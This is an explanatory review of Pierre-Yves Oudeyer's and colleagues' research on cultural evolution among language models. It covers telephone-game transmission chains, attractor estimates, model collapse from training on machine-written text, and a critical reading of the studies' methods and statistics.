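# Pierre-Yves Oudeyer on cultural evolution among language models and training on machine-written text

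## Oudeyer's view of AI as a carrier of culture, and the ideas behind the studies

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer is a researcher in the Flowers team in Bordeaux, part of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. He and his colleagues there study what happens to text as language models increasingly read and learn from each other's writing. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting likely continuations, which it learns to do from an enormous body of existing writing. People wrote nearly all of that text until a few years ago, but models now produce a growing share of it, so one model's habits and errors can pass into the next model's writing.

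Oudeyer co-authored the three main papers in this line of work, two of which Jérémy Perez led. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of models that exchange stories. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained successive models partly on the output of earlier ones, with Grgur Kovač and Perez as joint first authors. Oudeyer gives his own general view in essays he wrote alone for non-specialist readers.

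### Models as "models of culture"

Oudeyer (2025) bases his argument in *Generative AI as cultural transmission technology* on how developers build these systems. A model first learns to fill gaps in billions of texts, and human raters then score its answers. Both steps reward regularities in what people write and prefer, so the model holds a compressed record of values, common knowledge, social norms and ideas about what is interesting or true. It reproduces these regularities whenever somebody uses it, and Oudeyer holds that this amplifies them. He concludes that large models "are in fact models of culture". Their output reaches both people and other models, for instance on social networks where bots pose as users.

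Oudeyer's claim that models amplify cultural patterns, rather than just reproduce them, needs more support than the essay gives it. A model that copied each pattern at the rate found in its training text would leave that pattern's share of all writing unchanged. To amplify common patterns, models must produce them more often than their training text does, and Oudeyer cites no measurement of this. He also mentions the "homogenisation of thought" only once, in an opening list of challenges. The later part of the essay is about who decides which culture a model carries. Oudeyer likens choosing training texts and scoring rules to a form of education, compares it with how states set school curricula, and calls it a political question more than a technical one. Companies mostly make these choices internally. He adds that the techniques for instilling democratic values would also work for an organisation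 that wanted to control what people think.

Lack of variety is more prominent in the later essay, *AI Acculturation for All*. Oudeyer (2026) compares AI with the invention of writing, calls it a cultural transmission technology, and names a lack of diversity as a major limitation. He writes that AI systems asked for a metaphor about time will often reply with a flowing river, and that requests for business ideas or things to do in Paris also get similar answers. He gives no counts to support these examples. He also says that an American, a Chinese and a French system will give different accounts of Tiananmen. Both claims can be true if models give similar answers on everyday topics but differ on contested ones because of their makers' choices, but he does not say this explicitly.

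Data from the web give some support to the claim about sameness. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, ran an AI-text detector on monthly samples of websites from August 2022 to May 2025. Sites it classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33 per cent more similar to each other in meaning than the remaining sites. Overall diversity of meaning was also lower in months with more AI text, though the correlation was moderate (0.47) and cannot by itself establish a cause. The team found no significant loss of stylistic diversity.

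In the 2025 essay, Oudeyer repeats a forecast, credited to Europol, the European police agency, that generative AI could account for 90 per cent of online content by the end of 2026. Measured shares of text are far lower. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. The share was 35 per cent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues also found about 35 per cent among websites newly published by mid-2025. Both teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram, so their results are not fully independent. The highest recent count comes from the firm Graphite and covers only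 articles and listicles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that AI has produced about half of new articles and listicles since early 2025, and that growth has stalled.

### Cultural evolution and machine culture

The experiments borrow their concepts from cultural evolution, the study of why culture changes over time. Culture has a broader meaning in that field than in Oudeyer's essays. Perez and colleagues define it as any type of socially transmitted information, including skills and retold jokes as well as beliefs. They distinguish this from the culture of a particular group, as in "Western culture". Oudeyer is closer to the group sense when he writes that each AI carries a worldview. If texts grow shorter as models pass them on, that counts as cultural evolution in the papers, but it is little evidence of whose values the models spread.

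Researchers who study cultural evolution try to explain why some inventions survive while many others vanish. The Baku, a dream-eating demon made from parts of several animals, has survived in Japanese stories since at least the fifteenth century. Researchers of the "Californian" school explain such survival by analogy with natural selection. Many variants circulate, people favour some of them when they decide whom and what to copy, and the favoured variants spread. Learners may copy successful or prestigious people, follow the majority, or prefer certain content, such as information about social life. These researchers have used mathematics from population genetics to predict the effects of group size, network structure and copying accuracy.

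The "Parisian" school emphasises what happens within each act of transmission. People seldom copy a story exactly. They reconstruct it, and if they tend to alter it in the same direction, versions that began far apart drift towards a shared stable form, which the school calls an attractor. Suppose each retelling removes a tenth of the distance between a story's tone and a neutral tone. Few readers would notice the change after one retelling, but after twenty, only about 12 per cent of the distance remains, whether the story began angry or cheerful.

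The transmission chain, an experimental design that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932, makes such drift visible. Each participant receives a text, reworks it and passes the result to the next, as in the telephone game. Since each participant sees only one version, rival versions cannot compete, and a consistent drift points to transformation. Followers of the Parisian school have relied on experiments and historical records because formal models poorly capture what a mind does to a story. Perez and colleagues propose that language models can address this problem by retelling stories in simulations. They also warn that these models represent mainly Western culture and sometimes fail to play an assigned character, which limits what researchers can learn about people from the simulations.

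Another reason to run these experiments is that models now take part in culture themselves. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine Culture*, a 2023 article with Oudeyer among its fifteen authors, define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that machines now affect every part of the evolutionary process: generative systems add new variants, chatbots transmit knowledge, and recommendation algorithms select what people see. Some of this widens human culture. After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the quality of professional players' decisions, which had barely changed since 1950, rose sharply, and players began to find moves that were new to both people and the program. However, AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, whereas language models learn mainly to reproduce what people have written. Other scholars hold views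 close to Oudeyer's. *Technohybridism* (2026) places machine culture beside the argument of Farrell and colleagues (2025) that large models are cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

### Through the prompt and through training

Text can pass from one model to another through the prompt, the input a model responds to. For example, a news site's model might summarise an article, and another firm's model might turn the summary into a social-media post. If the summary leaves out a dissenting opinion, the post will lack it too. Neither model has changed, so both will treat the next article as they would have before. Perez and colleagues call such models frozen.

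Training works differently, because the text alters a later model. If a model writes thousands of travel posts recommending the same four sights in Paris, and a developer trains a new model on these posts, the new model will tend to recommend those sights to anyone who asks. It will do so even when the prompt contains no machine-written text, and even if the original posts have since been deleted.

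A model's ancestry can be partly inferred from its output. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models by comparing how they complete the same snippets of text, much as geneticists compare populations by their gene variants. The trees largely matched the known relationships.

### Model collapse and the dispute over its meaning

Most of the public worry about the training route concerns model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, models lose the rare cases, or "tails", of the original data. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

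Finite samples are enough to start the process. If a phrase occurs once in 10,000 sentences, and a model that reproduces this rate perfectly writes 5,000 sentences, the chance that the phrase never appears is about 61 per cent. If it doesn't appear, a new model trained only on those sentences can't learn it, and no later model can recover it. In the simplest mathematical version, Shumailov and colleagues show that repetition eventually eliminates every outcome except one. Each outcome's probability of being the survivor equals its frequency in the original data. This kind of loss is quite unlike attraction because separate chains would end in different places, a process evolutionary theorists call drift. Actual models also add errors because they have limited capacity to represent the data and their training procedures are imperfect.

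To test language models, the same team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and these continuations became the training set for the next generation. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Performance fell clearly when the researchers kept none of the original data, and only slightly when they mixed in a random 10 per cent of it at every generation. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with original data also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. The team also generated text with beam search, which favours high-probability wording and so tends to discard rare phrases even without repeated training.

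In that experiment, each new synthetic dataset largely replaced the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when the old data are kept. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Error on test stories rose each round when new stories replaced the old ones, but with accumulation it stayed level or fell for every model type and size tested. The amount of text alone does not explain the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when wholly synthetic datasets grew to the same size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were machine-written.

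A simpler case, in which each model fits a linear relation to noisy data generated by its predecessor, shows why keeping old data helps. If new data replace old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* rounds is proportional to *n*. If data accumulate, the batch from round *i* is only 1/*i* of the pool, so its noise moves the fit by roughly 1/*i* and adds about 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. For growing datasets with no original data, the contributions are of order 1/*i*, and their sum rises without limit, but only logarithmically. After 100 rounds, the three sums are 100 for replacement, 1.63 for accumulation and 5.2 for growing synthetic data.

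Accumulation did not protect every kind of model equally well. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures. The source of the synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the theory to networks of models that learn from each other and proves that, in the settings studied, a model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing if the data come from a stable source.

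Whether a slow decline counts as collapse depends on the definition. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 publications. Some definitions are based on error on real data. One counts any increase as collapse, while others require the increase to be catastrophic or to continue without limit. Other definitions are based on the shape of the output, and count it as collapse if variance vanishes, whole categories disappear or blur together, rare cases drop out, or things appear that the real data never contained. The last definition is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

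These differences have led researchers to interpret the same figure in opposite ways. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator repeatedly on a mixture that included its own output. The error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues required the error to grow without limit, so they took the plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the OPT-125m experiment, as presented in an earlier version of that paper. The error rose, then settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model, so there was no collapse if the term requires unlimited growth. But later generations also wrote passages that the original model would never have produced, which is collapse under another definition.

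Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the best-known catastrophic predictions assume developers throw away all earlier data, which developers do not do. They still regard the loss of rare cases as a serious threat. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are defending their own position, but this does not affect the count of conflicting definitions. Their paper, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, is on the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

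*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a general definition of collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes a new one, under which collapse occurs if the probability that a model ends up at least some fixed distance from the truth approaches one. Its reason is that a developer runs only one sequence of training rounds, so an average over many hypothetical sequences is of little use. *Context Collapse* (2026) makes a related argument for studying what happens in almost every individual run.

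Kovač and colleagues deal with the confusion by using two terms. They call any mismatch between generated text and the human text that models should imitate a "distribution shift", and they reserve "collapse" for harmful shifts, such as a loss of quality or diversity. For example, a distribution shift could change the political lean of generated posts from one generation to the next while their quality and diversity held steady.

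## Passing texts between models that do not learn

Prompting does not change the models, so any steady change in the texts must come from the instructions, from how the models rewrite the texts they receive, or from which texts they select to build on.

### A simulated population of storytellers

Perez and colleagues released open-source software in March 2024 that simulates a group of language models exchanging stories. Each member of the group, or agent, is a separate copy of the same model, in this case a version of the small model Mistral-7B. A network determines which agents are neighbours. The simulation has three steps:

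1. Every agent receives an opening prompt, such as "Tell me a story", and writes a story.
2. At the next generation, each agent receives a prompt that combines a personality (which may be blank), an instruction, and the stories its neighbours have just written.
3. Each agent writes a new story and passes it to its neighbours, and the second step repeats.

The software compares two stories by turning each into a list of numbers, one per word, using a method called TF-IDF. A word's number rises with how often it occurs in the story and falls with how many of the other stories contain it. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two lists, is 1 if the stories use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. The team reports the average similarity among stories of the same generation, between each generation and the previous one, and between each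 generation and the first. They call this measure semantic, but it depends only on shared words, so two versions of Cinderella told in different words would score as dissimilar.

In the first experiment, 50 agents passed a story along a single chain. Each agent was told that it had heard the story as a child and was asked to tell it to its own child. The story often passed through several agents unchanged and then changed abruptly, a pattern similar to one researchers have seen in human culture. From generation 14 to 41 the stories varied only slightly, which the team takes as a possible sign of an attractor. One chain cannot establish this, because an attractor should draw in stories from many starting points. The instruction to "tell that story" also encourages repetition, which may partly explain the periods without change.

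The other three experiments used 10 agents over 10 generations, with five runs per condition. By default, agents had to pick the two stories they preferred and combine them.

- **Network shape.** The team compared a network in which everyone is connected, a circle, and a "caveman" network of two close-knit groups of five. Stories grew more alike in all three, fastest in the fully connected network and slowest in the circle.
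- **Instruction.** Stories also converged when agents had to repeat a story or make minor changes to one. They did not converge when agents had to write something as different as possible from what they received.
- **Personality.** Agents that had to pretend to be uncreative produced less variation than "creative" ones. Groups with half of each behaved more like the creative groups, perhaps because in a fully connected network each creative agent's story reaches everybody.

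Perez and colleagues call these results preliminary but conclude that, because the simulations reproduce known findings, language models are "an adequate tool for generating hypotheses" about human culture. The network result only weakly supports this. In a fully connected group of ten, each agent receives nine stories, and any two agents share eight of them, whereas in a circle they share at most one. Identical models that combine nearly identical inputs will write similar stories, but so would a program that drew words at random from its neighbours' texts. The match with known findings therefore does not show that models transform stories as people do, which the team hoped simulations could capture. Better evidence would be a simulation that predicted a transformation nobody had yet observed, followed by an experiment that found it in people. However, a tool for generating hypotheses does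 not always have to be right, since experiments can weed out bad hypotheses.

The default instruction lets agents choose between rival stories, so the simulations combine the selection that the Californian school emphasises with the transformation that the Parisian school emphasises. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes the framework as having no selection, which is true only in the sense that no agent drops out because its stories are unpopular.

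In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti, Oudeyer and colleagues had models play Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. Groups of six GPT-3.5 agents had 200 steps to make as many items as they could, and each agent's prompt listed what its neighbours had tried. Groups that worked in pairs, with occasional visits between pairs, made more items than fully connected groups. Experiments with people have found the same, probably because separate pairs explore different paths. But the advantage appeared only when the researchers automatically gave each new item to all the finder's neighbours. Otherwise, agents were slow to copy each other's discoveries, and the two kinds of group did equally well. The changing pairs also did better than fully connected groups when agents combined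 items at random, so this match with human groups does not depend on human-like thinking.

### The telephone game

In their second study, Perez and colleagues used transmission chains, so agents had no rival versions to choose from. They tested six models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Llama 3 from Meta, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral. The 20 initial texts were human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social-media comments. Each chain had one of three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran each combination of model, text and task five times for 50 steps, producing 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

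The team measured four properties at every step. A classifier estimated toxicity, the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful. A program that rates the emotional tone of words scored positivity from −1 to 1. The team measured difficulty with the Gunning-Fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. They measured length in characters.

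One chain began with an angry comment to a supposed friend who had accused the writer of lying and mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the comment had become a short, firm note ending the friendship. The "take inspiration" chain ended with an uplifting passage on authentic relationships, and the "continue" chain with a tribute to a dead friend.

Most of the properties kept changing after the first step. For most models and tasks, their distributions at later steps became significantly different, in the statistical sense, from those after the first step, though this happened less often with rephrasing. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero in almost every case. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them.

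Mistral-7B sometimes broke down when continuing a text. In one chain about making xiangqi, or Chinese chess, accessible to disabled players, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step. By step 45 the text consisted only of hashtags with brief descriptions. Perez and colleagues compare this to model collapse, although no model had trained on the output. They removed such hashtags before the main analysis, which therefore leaves out Mistral-7B's most extreme behaviour.

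### Calculating an attractor

To locate an attractor, the team plotted each chain's final value for a property against its initial value and fitted a straight line:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

Here *I* is the intercept and *s* the slope. An attractor is a value that the line leaves unchanged, so its position *x* satisfies *x* = *I* + *sx*, which gives *x* = *I*/(1 − *s*). Each application of the line multiplies the distance from this point by *s*, so values approach it whenever *s* lies between −1 and 1. The team defines the attractor's strength as 1 − *s*. If the slope is 0, the initial value has no effect on the final one and the strength is 1. If the slope is 1, differences between initial texts are fully preserved and the strength is 0. The paper gives strength a range of 0 to 1, but 1 − *s* stays in that range only if the slope is not negative.

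Suppose the line for toxicity has *I* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.2, and a text starts at 0.9. Its predicted toxicity at the end of the chain is 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.20. If the final text then starts a second chain, the prediction is 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.06. With further chains, the predicted toxicity approaches the attractor, 0.02/(1 − 0.2) = 0.025. The attractor's strength is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Applying the line once predicts the result of all 50 steps, so the attractor is an extrapolation, and the text may still be some way from it when the experiment ends.

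Strength also depends on the length of the chain. If every step removes the same share of the remaining distance to the attractor, a share of only about 3 per cent gives a strength of 0.8 after 50 steps. The same process would have a strength of about 0.28 after 10 steps, although the attractor's position would be the same.

### What changes the attractors

Every combination of model, task and property had a slope between −1 and 1, and so an attractor by this definition. Attraction was strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, with a difference of 0.22 to 0.42 (95 per cent interval). Part of this difference follows from the design. Agents had to output only their new text, so the second agent in a "continue" chain usually received the continuation without the original. To test whether the freedom to change a text matters in itself, the team asked Llama3-8B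 for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical" and kept the rest of the instruction the same. For every property except length, attraction grew with the amount of change allowed.

Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties, exceeding attraction for length by between 0.24 and 0.47. Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. The two freer tasks led to more positive texts than rephrasing did.

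Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, strengthened attraction only in fairly constrained tasks. The team also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning changed the strength of the attractor for toxicity and its position for difficulty and length. This suggests that developers can alter the outcome of repeated rewriting, though the study does not identify which part of fine-tuning is responsible.

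Perez and colleagues use these findings to argue against judging models on single replies, which is how most benchmarks work. Their main example compares Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on the "take inspiration" task. Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic, so a developer who tested only single replies might choose the wrong model.

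However, this reversal comes from chains that began with one of the 20 texts. Across all texts and tasks, the estimated toxicity attractors of the two models do not differ significantly, and the interval rules out a gap larger than about 0.006 on the scale from 0 to 1. The paper's main text reports that the Llama models have higher toxicity attractors than some of the others, but the appendix gives intervals for these differences, and all of them include zero. The comparison of early and late steps across all chains is therefore better evidence for the argument than this example.

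The statistics also do not show whether models or tasks differ in where their difficulty and length attractors lie. The intervals for these differences are about 5.5 units wide, as wide as the statistical model's starting assumptions would produce without any data. Failing to find differences is therefore very weak evidence that there are none.

### Problems with a single fixed point

Any slope between −1 and 1 yields an attractor, so finding one in every condition is less impressive than it sounds. With *I* = 0.03 and *s* = 0.95, the formula gives an attractor at 0.6, but a text that starts at 0.2 reaches only 0.22 after 50 steps. The team accepts that attraction is a matter of degree, so it reports each attractor's strength as well as its position.

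High strength can also be misleading, because it means only that the initial value no longer predicts the final value. The final values may still vary widely. If a model ignored its input and wrote texts of random length, the slope would be about zero and the strength about 1, however much the lengths varied.

This matters for the Llama 3 models, whose positivity scores split into two peaks. Suppose half of all chains end at 0.9 and half at −0.7, regardless of where they start. The fitted line is then flat, and the formula gives a perfect attractor at 0.1, a score that no text has. Two attractors, or a full distribution, would describe this result better.

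Perez and colleagues checked their method by estimating the attractors from the first 10 steps and comparing them with the texts at step 50. The distributions had moved towards the predicted positions, and they seemed narrower where the predicted attraction was stronger. This is useful evidence because the estimates did not use the later steps. But the team judged the match by eye and gave no measure of error, so the check does not show how accurate the method is or how it compares with a model that allows two peaks.

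An older approach, Bayesian iterated learning, deals with distributions directly. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before seeing data. It updates these probabilities using the previous learner's output, then produces data for the next. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that such a chain converges to the learners' prior. In a related experiment, people learned a relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, their answers settled on a rising straight line, whatever relation the chain started with.

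Perez and colleagues chose not to use this Bayesian framework because it assumes that language models have priors as people do. Their method tracks a measurable trait of the text instead of a learner's beliefs, but it does not explain why an attractor lies where it does. The Bayesian account attributes an attractor's position to the learner's initial expectations. It could also accommodate the Llama 3 results more easily, because a prior can have two peaks.

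### Repetition can raise or lower diversity

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tracked the sentences themselves instead of scores such as toxicity. They treated rewriting as a Markov chain in which each possible sentence is a state, and the probability of moving to another sentence depends only on the current sentence, the model and the prompt. They took 450 opening sentences from book summaries, film scripts and news articles, and had four models rephrase each one 50 times.

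When a model always chose the most probable next word, chains usually began repeating one sentence or a short cycle of sentences within a few steps. For example, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models sampled words according to their probabilities, they produced many more distinct sentences. In longer runs with GPT-4o-mini, between 66 and 76 per cent of chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 of 500 steps.

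Repetition can therefore increase or decrease diversity, depending on the starting point. If 100 chains start from the same sentence, random word choices will spread them over many different ones. If they start from 100 different wordings of one idea and the model strongly prefers a few of these, the chains will end with fewer distinct sentences than they began with. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over sentences. It can never fall if, for every sentence, the probabilities of moving to it from each possible sentence add up to 1. Language models do not generally meet this condition, so entropy can rise or fall.

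Both outcomes also occurred in the telephone game's "take inspiration" task, where chains that started with very similar texts drifted apart in meaning, while chains that started with very different texts moved closer together. A chain that keeps producing new sentences can still have an attractor in Perez and colleagues' sense. Geng and colleagues count any change in wording as a new sentence, so the wording can keep changing while the sentences' toxicity stays close to zero.

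*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* reports that repeated paraphrasing tends to settle into cycles, such as an alternation between two forms, even with more randomness or with alternating prompts and models. Such cycles are harder to reconcile with a single fixed point. Geng and colleagues found that randomness greatly delayed exact repetition, so the frequency of these cycles may depend on how similar two sentences must be to count as the same. The telephone game's formula would miss a two-step cycle because it uses only the first text and the fiftieth output.

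The six models in the telephone game date from 2023 and 2024, so the attractors of current models may lie elsewhere. Most of the chains also used only one model, whereas texts online pass between many. In a small test that alternated Mistral-7B with Llama3-8B, the attractor often, but not always, lay between those of the two models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves or with each other. Each model showed a characteristic pattern when talking to itself, and in mixed debates some models pulled their partners towards their own style more than others did.

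## Training on machine-written text: which human data make the losses worse

Kovač and colleagues studied chains in which each model's writing helps to train later models, and asked whether the human text in the mixture affects how far the output drifts. Several teams had already run such chains. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned successive models on their predecessors' output and measured the variety of their wording, grammar and meaning. But most of these studies used only one or a few collections of human text and treated the results as general. Kovač worked on the problem as a doctoral student in Bordeaux. Oudeyer and Peter Ford Dominey, who co-wrote Kovač's paper, supervised the thesis, *Building, evaluating and understanding socio-cultural AI* (2025).

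### The training loop

Each chain follows the same steps:

1. The team fine-tunes a base model on 8,000 human texts.
2. The model writes 4,000*r* texts. The synthetic-data ratio, *r*, is the share of machine-written text among the texts added at each generation.
3. These texts go into a pool together with 4,000(1 − *r*) new human texts.
4. The team takes a fresh base model, fine-tunes it on 4,000 texts drawn from the pool, and returns to step 2.

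A chain runs for 20 generations, and the team repeats it with five random seeds. The base model at each generation is one of four small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM-1.7B and Falcon3-1B. Each generation starts from a fresh copy, so only the texts pass from one generation to the next.

If *r* is 1/4, each model writes 1,000 texts, and the team adds 3,000 new human ones. When the last model trains, the pool holds 19 such batches, or 57,000 human texts and 19,000 machine-written ones. The last model trains on 4,000 of these texts. About a quarter of them are machine-written, but only around 50 come from its immediate predecessor. The pool keeps old data, as in the accumulation experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In those experiments the training sets grew with the pool, but here they stay the same size.

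The sampling settings may also contribute to the losses. The team uses a high temperature of 1.5 but excludes any word less than a fifth as probable as the most probable one. This filter keeps the text coherent, but it also removes some rare wordings each time a model writes, even if the model has learned them well. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of repeated training and filtering.

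On the web, many models learn from many others at once. In a pilot experiment, the team varied the number of models per generation from 1 to 20 and found the same general relation between *r* and the losses. The pilot used a cruder quality scale with only three scores, and the team did not repeat it with the final scale because of the computing required.

### Measuring quality and diversity

The team measures semantic diversity by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating the average distance between the embeddings. A set of posts about football, tax and gardening would score higher than a set of posts about one football match.

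To measure quality, the team has a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, score each text from 0 to 100. In the prompt, 0 means a text that is meaningless, cut off or repetitive, and 100 means one "addressing a complex topic with advanced vocabulary, phrasing, and style". On a standard set of machine-written stories, the scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.52, about as well as a judge that Chen and colleagues (2023) had found better than many other measures.

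A correlation of 0.52 means that the model's scores account for only about 27 per cent of the variation in human ratings. Averages over thousands of texts can still be informative because random errors largely cancel out, but systematic errors remain. For example, under the prompt's criteria, a witty tweet in plain words should score lower than a laboured one on a complex subject. A fall in "quality" may therefore partly reflect a move towards simpler writing. The scores were also tested on stories, which is limited evidence that they are reliable for tweets, Reddit posts and encyclopaedia articles.

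The team divides each measure at the last generation by its value after the first fine-tuning, to separate the effect of repetition from that of a single round of fine-tuning. If quality falls from 60 to 45, the relative score is 0.75. A score of 1 means no change, and lower scores mean larger losses. This corrects for different starting points, but not for how much further each measure can fall. In one comparison, a low-quality dataset showed no loss of quality because its texts were already close to the bottom of the scale.

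### How much machine-written text it takes

When the human data were tweets, quality and diversity barely changed at *r* = 1/16, where 250 of every 4,000 texts added were machine-written. The losses were larger at 1/8 and 1/4 and levelled off from 1/2 upwards.

Two studies found a 35 per cent share of AI text among recent web pages, which lies between the ratios of 1/4 and 1/2. Models trained on the web will not necessarily show similar losses, because developers of large models filter their data and train on far more than 4,000 texts, and the ratio at which losses begin may depend on both.

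The losses also depend on the kind of text. Kovač and colleagues repeated the experiment with five datasets: two from Twitter, including one of posts by US senators, two from Reddit, and one from Wikipedia. The size of the shifts differed between datasets. With the Wikipedia data, diversity fell most at middle values of *r*, whereas in the other datasets and in earlier studies the damage was greatest at high values.

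The team attributes this to models learning more readily from text that fits their existing tendencies, as machine-written text does because similar models wrote it. This difference hardly matters when *r* is low, because there is so much human text, or when *r* is high, because almost all the text is machine-written. At middle values, the model learns mostly from the machine-written texts, which are only part of the data. With *r* at 1/2, for example, a model that learned nothing from the human texts would in effect learn from 2,000 texts instead of 4,000, and so lose more of the rare cases.

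They tested this reasoning with a toy model that replaces texts with whole numbers from 0 to *N*. The "human" distribution gives every number the same probability. The "model" is a table of how often each number occurs in a sample of *N* numbers. At each of 20 steps, the simulation draws *N* numbers, a fraction *r* from the current table and the rest from the human distribution, and builds a new table from them. To represent the model's existing tendencies, the team multiplied the table's entries for even numbers by a factor that made those numbers more likely. In some versions they also removed even numbers from the human distribution, so the human data no longer matched the model's tendencies.

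In 50 simulations for each setting, the greatest losses came at middle ratios only when the model favoured even numbers and the human data had none. This happened whether or not old data stayed in the pool. However, the simulation as the paper describes it could not produce this result. Every even number would have a count of zero in the first table, and multiplying by any factor would leave it at zero. The simulation must have had some other source of even numbers, such as a small starting probability for each.

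Even with that gap filled, the toy model shows only that such a preference could produce the pattern, not that it did so with Wikipedia. The explanation is also doubtful because developers commonly include Wikipedia in base models' initial training data, so human Wikipedia articles should fit the models' tendencies better than most human writing does. The team could check the explanation by measuring whether the models learn faster from the machine-written articles than from the human ones, and whether this difference is larger for Wikipedia than for tweets.

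### Relating the losses to properties of the human text

Five datasets are too few to show which property of the human text matters, because they differ in topic, length, tone and much else. Kovač and colleagues therefore divided the human data into 800 clusters and ran 1,600 chains, two per cluster. They formed the clusters by mapping the texts' embeddings to two dimensions and grouping nearby texts in many different ways.

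They then used regression to estimate how the relative quality and diversity of a cluster's chains varied with each of six properties of the cluster, holding the other five constant. The properties included lexical diversity (variety of wording), semantic diversity, quality, average length and "Gaussianity", which is meant to measure how closely the texts' positions on the map follow a single bell-shaped distribution.

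Lexical diversity was the most consistent predictor of the outcome. It was significant 11 times, compared with seven each for quality and length, five for semantic diversity and four for Gaussianity. Losses tended to be larger in clusters with more varied wording and smaller in clusters with higher quality or more varied meaning.

At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a property with no effect would appear significant in about one regression in 20. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain 11 significant results, but it could more plausibly explain some of the four or five. The clusters can also share texts, which makes the regressions look more certain than they are unless the calculation allows for the overlap.

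These counts are a safer guide to importance than the size of the coefficients, which depends on the units. If length is measured in characters and semantic diversity ranges from 0 to 1, the coefficient for length will be tiny even if length matters more. Coefficients are comparable only if the researchers first standardise the properties, for instance by expressing each in standard deviations. In an ordinary regression, standardising doesn't change a coefficient's sign or significance.

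### Varied wording with little variety of meaning

Suppose one cluster contains 1,000 complaints about late parcels. They use slang, misspellings, brand names and insults, so few phrases recur, but nearly all make the same point. Another cluster contains 1,000 plain questions, each on a different subject but worded alike, such as "How do I fix a leaking tap?" and "How do I train a puppy?" The regressions predict larger losses for the complaints, which vary more in phrasing but less in meaning.

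One possible reason is that a small model can't learn hundreds of rare spellings and phrases from 4,000 texts, so it replaces them with common ones, and the originals never appear in later models' training data. The filter on improbable words would have a similar effect. Kovač and colleagues tested neither mechanism.

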